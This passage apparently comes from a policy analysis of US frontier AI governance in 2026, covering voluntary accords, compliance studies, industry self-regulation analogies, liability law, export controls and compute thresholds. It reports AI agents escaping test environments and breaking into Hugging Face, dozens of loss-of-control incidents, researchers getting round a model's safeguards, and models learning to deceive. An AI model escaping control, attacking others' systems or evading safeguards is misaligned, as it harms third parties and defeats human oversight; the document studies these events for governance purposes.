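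A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no means of enforcing it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reproduces the White House wording, in which the companies promise only that they "will aim" to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could honestly approve a weak control that worked as designed.

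Still, the deadlines are an improvement on most voluntary promises because outsiders can check whether they are met. On 1 January anyone can ask six companies who their auditor is, and any company that can't name one will have broken its promise. If a company meets a deadline, it will be harder to tell whether the accord made a difference, because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The accord also leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law "over time".

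### How the companies kept earlier promises

The Biden White House collected similar promises in 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024.

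They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws or has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and discussed the rest with their colleagues to settle them.

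The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Among the other signatories of the 2026 accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, while xAI had never made the 2023 commitments. Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74% and the remaining companies 41%, but membership may not have caused the difference. The commitments fitted the Forum's members best, since some of the other companies hardly develop models, so the members might have scored well without the Forum.

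The companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government through a channel the researchers accepted. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. None of the four layers in the 2026 accord deals specifically with the theft of weights.

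These figures measure what companies can show, which may differ from what they do. A company has good reason to keep some of its security secret, so it may deserve more credit than it got. Several companies met the commitment to label AI-made pictures and sound only because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also had no baseline from before the promises, so a high-scoring company might have done the same things anyway.

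*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had promised. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

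The industry's immaturity cannot explain the whole shortfall. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry will naturally do badly against a standard from aviation. But they also report that a company could score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything, by copying the best practice already in use among its peers on every criterion.

The gap between the best existing practices and the typical company was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices combined would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks got no marks for internal audit. The accord's internal teams, auditors and board committees therefore address a real weakness. The accord does much less about vague promises, which matter more now that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework,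 because a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause will not often be in violation.

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July. Its reviewers used public data and information from the companies to grade nine of them in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

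The institute campaigns for binding standards and signed the coalition letter to the Senate in September, so low grades help its case. However, Mistral, the leading European developer, came last even though it works under the strictest AI law of any Western company in the index. That complicates the institute's case, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the law against developers like Mistral when the index appeared, so the result may be due more to the lack of enforcement than to the law being ineffective.

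All these studies rely heavily on what companies disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audit exists. People who work at the labs are best placed to see whether their companies comply.

### What staff told Axios

In November 2026 some of those people talked to the press. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also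 debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Defenders of self-governance can cite this in support of their view. The companies tested the models, found a problem, and did not release them, all without a regulator's involvement. Employees with doubts evidently felt able to voice them. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

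The same facts also support the case for a regulator. If the staff are right, the public's only protection from a model its makers cannot control is a decision by executives who have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. Holding back a release may not be enough, as Anthropic acknowledged in saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That employees talked to a reporter also suggests they did not fully trust their company's procedures.

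A record of how often managers overrule such warnings would show which of the two readings is right, but no lab publishes one. The little evidence available is discouraging. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. That is only one case at one company, and the Axios report gives no figure for "many" employees. But a company's own staff are its best-informed critics, and under self-governance they can advise and protest but cannot stop a release.

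### Chemical plants

Other industries have tried self-governance for much longer, and economists have measured some of the results. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded at the end of the decade with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies. Members assessed their own progress, and in the early years the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that lagged.

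King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated the expected emissions of a plant of a given size and line of business, and compared each company's actual emissions with that estimate. This let them test whether members of the programme improved faster than other chemical companies.

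The industry as a whole got cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. Companies in the trade association therefore faced the same problem as Lab A and Lab B.

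*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) again found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme, by about 16%. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, published by the same two economists that year, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes work best on harm that falls on the company itself, and AI labs would likely be better at preventing failures that embarrass them than at preventing strangers from misusing their models.

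King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's failure only because a federal law required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions in the same units. No such register exists for AI labs, so a similar program for AI might fail for years without anyone being able to prove it.

### Nuclear reactors

A widely admired example of industry self-policing in America is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work, and grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with the others at a closed annual meeting.

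The industry's record improved greatly. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-member reactors to compare. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed.

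*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's standard history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes a case in which peer pressure failed until the regulator stepped in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

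Financial incentives reinforce the peer pressure. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator to contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed the owner's liability insurance. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling to supplement government oversight, not replace it.

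### Which conditions hold for AI labs

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company inspects it | No | Yes, peers from other utilities | Partly; six labs have promised to hire auditors |
| A bad inspection costs the company money | No | Yes, through insurance | No |
| A regulator can shut down a member that ignores criticism | Not for breaching the codes | Yes | Not under any standing US law for AI labs |
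| One member's accident hurts the others | Through reputation | Through reputation and by law | Through reputation |
| Members compete for the same customers | Yes | Hardly, in INPO's early years | Fiercely |
| Every company in the industry belongs | No | Yes | No |

America had a powerful environmental regulator in the 1990s too, so having a regulator does not by itself explain the difference. The Environmental Protection Agency enforced its own rules and had no particular interest in whether a company followed the Responsible Care codes. But everyone in the nuclear industry knew that its regulator could close a plant over the same kinds of failings that INPO's inspectors looked for.

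Like nuclear operators, AI labs are few enough to watch one another, and they share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress's questions extended beyond OpenAI. But a lab can also gain from a rival's disaster if frightened customers switch to it. Utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they couldn't gain customers this way and could easily open their plants to one another's engineers. Anthropic would be much less willing to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks examining an unreleased model, and antitrust lawyers might object if it did.

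An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need independent inspectors, whereas the nuclear industry could use peers. It would also need someone to act on the inspectors' findings. The Frontier Model Forum's stated aims do not include inspecting its members, and the accord's auditors will report to a board committee at the company that hired them. The federal government has come closest to the nuclear regulator's role with the export controls it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. But no rule connects such an order to a lab's safety record, so the result of an audit need not affect whether a lab receives one.

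## Whether existing law is enough

An AI lab can currently ignore its auditor without losing money, but anyone it injures can sue. American judges, prosecutors and consumer agencies had power over AI companies long before any legislature passed a law on frontier models. Many opponents of new rules think those powers are enough, or would be if officials used them.

### The case for general law

The main tool is negligence, the rule that whoever fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that results. A judge or jury decides after the harm occurs what care was reasonable, so nobody has to predict the technology. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios that could receive weather reports, and no statute required them to. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the owner liable for not supplying them,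 reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same logic, an AI lab could not excuse a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors' safeguards were just as weak.

Other branches of law cover some of what negligence misses. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective goods, in some cases without proof of carelessness. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but a revised EU directive expressly includes it and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Consumer protection statutes forbid deceptive claims, including claims about safety. Computer-crime law forbids breaking into other people's machines, and sector regulators supervise the hospitals, banks and airlines that use AI.

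The Trump administration's official position is close to this view. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that courts and existing agencies can correct harms as they appear, whereas rules written in advance block products before anyone can judge them. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said in 2024 that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", though that doesn't rule out support for new laws.

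*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes new rules for large developers but notes that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

State attorneys general have begun to sue OpenAI under existing law, without needing a statute on frontier models. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a ten-count complaint over harm linked to ChatGPT, which combines claims under the state's deceptive-practices statute with claims of negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraud. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by mid-November.

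### Shavell's four factors

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm, while regulation requires precautions beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

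**Knowledge.** If a company understands the danger better than officials do, a regulator will tend to order the wrong precautions, so it is better to let the company choose its own and pay for its mistakes. AI labs understand their models better than officials do. But they do not know how likely a catastrophe is, as Anthropic's inconclusive biological tests showed, and the government knows some things that they don't. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A lab may know its own software best and still be a poor judge of what a foreign intelligence service could do with it. The labs' knowledge is therefore a reason to prefer liability on most engineering questions, but less so on weapons and hacking.

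**Ability to pay.** A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so liability gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. This is a minor problem when a chatbot gives one customer bad advice, but a severe one for the catastrophes that the state AI laws address.

A wrongdoer may never be sued if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later, or is hard to trace. With AI, tracing is likely to be the main difficulty. If a criminal uses a model to design a pathogen, the victims' families may never learn which model it was, and if they do, the lab will argue that the criminal caused the deaths. A company that is hacked may not discover that an AI agent was responsible. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of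 agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, anyone harmed in the other incidents might not have known whom to sue.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because the courts spend nothing on an accident that never happens, while a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. The advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because there are few companies to inspect (five to ten in the United States, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count) and because large lawsuits are slow, while a lab can replace its whole range of models several times in a year. For example, Santa Clara County in California sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, other local governments joined in, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

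Shavell expected serious risks to need both liability and regulation, with more regulation where companies could not pay damages or might escape suit. By that standard, liability can address much of the risk from ordinary accidents involving AI, but not from catastrophes.

### A $1 trillion harm and a $50 billion company

Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. Society gains $5 billion and the precaution costs $1 billion, so the lab ought to take it.

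But suppose the lab can pay at most $50 billion. The precaution then cuts its expected liability from $500 million, which is 1% of $50 billion, to $250 million. A lab that cares only about money won't spend $1 billion to save $250 million. It would need to have $200 billion at stake to break even on the precaution, or $400 billion if it also had an even chance of avoiding a lawsuit.

These figures are invented, and real labs differ in how much they could pay. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth trillions of dollars and could cover much more of the damage from such a disaster than a smaller company. An independent lab may also be worth a lot, but that value depends on future sales, and much of it could disappear on the day of the disaster. The people who run labs also care about things besides money, including their own survival, so the example probably understates how careful they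 would be.

One reply from defenders of liability is to make it strict, so that the lab pays whether or not it was careless. Victims would then not have to prove what went wrong inside a system that its makers do not fully understand. However, the calculation above already assumes strict liability. A negligence rule would give the lab slightly more reason to take the precaution if courts treated it as reasonable care, because taking it would remove all liability. The lab would then save the whole $500 million, which is still only half of what the precaution costs.

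Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake. If the lab had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, and insurers priced the risk correctly, the precaution would cut the premium by $1 billion. Together with the $250 million saving on the lab's own liability, that would exceed the cost of the precaution. But that much cover would be hard to find. The nuclear industry's pool under the Price-Anderson Act comes to roughly $16 billion. Insurers would also have to tell careful labs from careless ones without any record of past AI catastrophes, so they would probably need to inspect labs much as a regulator would.

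*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes using punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. A court cannot collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, but it can make a lab pay heavily for a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Suppose the same carelessness creates a 20% chance of a $100 million accident, and the precaution cuts this to 10%. The smaller accident would have to cost the lab $7.5 billion, or 75 times the harm, before the precaution was worth taking. The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. With punitive damages at nine times the compensation, the precaution would save the lab $350 million in all. Courts can sometimes consider the harm that might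 have happened, which could allow higher awards.

The table gives what the lab would save under each rule by spending $1 billion on the precaution.

| Rule | Saving to the lab |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the lab could pay for everything | $5 billion |
| Strict liability, with $50 billion to lose | $250 million |
| The same, plus punitive damages for smaller accidents | $350 million |
| Negligence, with $50 billion to lose | $500 million |
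| Strict liability, with $50 billion to lose and $200 billion of insurance | $1.25 billion |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Shavell's economic case for liability is similar.

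The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of state law that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and he alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing, and that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

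Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop these practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay civil penalties. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it controls. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted hundreds of thousands of violations, at $1,250 each.

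The case is at its earliest stage. A week after Bonta filed it, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) could report only the filing and his comments on it. A defendant in California normally has thirty days after being served to respond, so a ruling on the merits is still some time away. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified.

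The suit already shows that general law has considerable reach. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued within four months of the break-in, while Congress was still circulating drafts. His investigators also seem to have learned of many more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

The public nuisance claim could still fail. California courts held lead paint makers liable for public nuisance, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. A lab that said nothing about its precautions would be harder to accuse of lying about them, so deception law gives labs a reason to promise less.

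Pusateri's complaint also points to a limit of existing law. If every major lab has the problem, an order against OpenAI would change the others' behavior only if the suit frightened them. If Bonta wins, a San Francisco judge whose court has no engineers on staff may have to decide how a lab should isolate and monitor its agents, and the resulting safety standard would apply to only one company.

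### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 request

The federal government moved much faster than California in June 2026. The executive order of 2 June had asked officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would jointly choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

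Ten days later the government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody.

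The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

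The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws when it tested them. It nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

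On 26 June, at the request of officials, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July.

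Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI was free to refuse the request in June, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Lutnick's letter also resembles a licence because it attaches conditions to Anthropic's permission and reserves the power to withdraw it.

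Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that distrusts this administration, but people elsewhere on the political spectrum read the events similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto "licensing/preapproval regime". Kristian Stout, who had praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, warned on the day it was signed that the voluntary reviews could become gatekeeping that favoured established companies (International Center for Law & Economics, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

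Still, no American statute makes it an offence to release a model without approval. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose mandatory permits without a statute. That protects a lab only if it is willing to sue. Anthropic disputed the directive's reasoning but complied the same day, and it had its models back in less than three weeks.

The episode showed that the government can already get a model with hundreds of millions of users withdrawn within hours. In an emergency, existing law is much stronger than its critics sometimes suggest. But export controls are aimed at foreigners, and they stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A lab that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including dangerous ones. The controls also worked because Anthropic kept the weights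 on servers it controlled. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, for published weights, export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

The larger weakness is the lack of any public standard. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to infer what to fix. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. He argues that a president could use secret rules to hold back one company's model while clearing a favoured competitor's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that officials and companies improvised the decision on Fable 5 and that nobody has settled who has the authority to make the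 next one.

This may be worse for an AI lab than regulation, because the lab faces a regulator's most drastic power without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that normally come with it. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

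### Proposals to mend liability

Legislators could instead fix liability law and leave release decisions to the companies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done some of this. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have written into statute a duty of reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages from a developer whose breach caused such harm. Judges might have found this duty in the common law anyway, but with the statute, developers would have known about it in advance.

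Some federal proposals would expand AI developers' liability, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, settling one of the main uncertainties in how American law applies to them. More recently, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would shield developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, but only if the developers publish certain information about their models.

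The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a problem that the SAFE AI Act draft would address by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The main federal computer-crime statute generally requires intentional unauthorized access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack another company. Employers must usually pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not an employee. A victim could still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove what the lab should have done differently, and the lab would hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would only need to show that the lab's model caused the damage.

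Such a rule would suit accidents in which a lab loses control of its own model. It would do less about deliberate misuse, because a model that helps a criminal build a weapon may be doing exactly what its user intended. It also might not cost a lab much after a near miss. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and compensation for that might be small even though the attack was serious. Under the draft, the $50 billion company could still lose no more than $50 billion. That may be one reason the draft does not rely on liability alone and would also put government evaluators inside the labs.

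## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A statute must define "lab" before it can put evaluators inside labs. OpenAI is plainly a lab, unlike a hospital that uses ChatGPT to summarise its notes. The difficult cases include a start-up that has spent billions but sold nothing, and a company that retrains a model somebody else built.

### The use, the model or the company

A law can regulate particular uses of AI, models with certain properties, or companies of a certain size. Rules about use leave developers free to experiment, and they let regulators who know a field, such as medicine or lending, decide what is acceptable there. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can burden far more people than rules for developers do. They cite HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected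 someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Because a social media algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement, an employer might have needed an assessment just to post a vacancy. The employer also couldn't do much about the dangers that worry frontier regulators. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users probably wouldn't notice, and they couldn't retrain it if they did.

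Rules about models put the burden on the developer, who can change the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 took this approach. But some dangers do not come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone.

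Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than each model. A drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product, but a bank's conduct can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They see AI labs as more like banks, because labs keep changing their models, safeguards and tools. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulating the company would allow the duties to cover security and staffing as well as models. A regulator could also ask for regular reports without having to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

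This is convincing about what the duties should cover, but it leaves a gap in who is covered. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a small company could build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to that.

### How a compute threshold works

A developer can estimate a model's training computation, the measure most American laws and bills rely on, from two numbers. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. So:

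training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Only active parameters count, because many models use just part of their network for each token. Training a model with a trillion (10^12) active parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is just above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and in the federal FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.

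No developer reaches 10^26 operations by accident, because that would take about 69 million hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. Toner and Fist, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) while Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board, saw this as one advantage of a compute threshold, because it automatically exempts small developers. They added that computation is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, strongly correlated with ability. A developer also knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so a law can impose duties in advance.

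The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model with 10^11 active parameters, trained on the same 2 × 10^13 tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and just cross it. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has comparable capabilities. Under the July FRONTIER bill, by contrast, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition however dangerous it turns out to be.

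No research shows that danger begins at 10^26. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of SB 1047 chose the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. A rough proxy is acceptable in law, but developers can easily avoid this one. The developer in the example could train on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens instead of 2 × 10^13, and the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

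### Why the measure ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10^26 model two years later with an eighth of the computation, or 1.5 × 10^25. The new model would presumably be as dangerous as the old one, but it would fall below the American threshold.

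A developer can save even more by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Suppose the large model writes 5 × 10^12 tokens of training text for a model with 10^11 parameters. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. But producing the text took the large model about 10^25 operations, at two per parameter per token, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. The EU's presumption therefore applies only if the operations used to produce the text count, and under the Commission's guidelines they generally do. The July FRONTIER bill counts the original training run and later modifications, but its definition does not mention producing the training data. An early version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

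Computation used after training also matters. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better the longer it reasons. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training threshold. Running many copies together has a similar effect. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, but a training threshold applies to each one separately.

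Even the training total has become harder to calculate. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, about 99% of the computation went into the initial training on text. By mid-2025, observers estimated that later stages of training accounted for 10% to 20% of the total. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 1.5 × 10^25 on later stages exceeds the American threshold only if both count, as they do in the FRONTIER bill. Other questions are still open, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to be restarted. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

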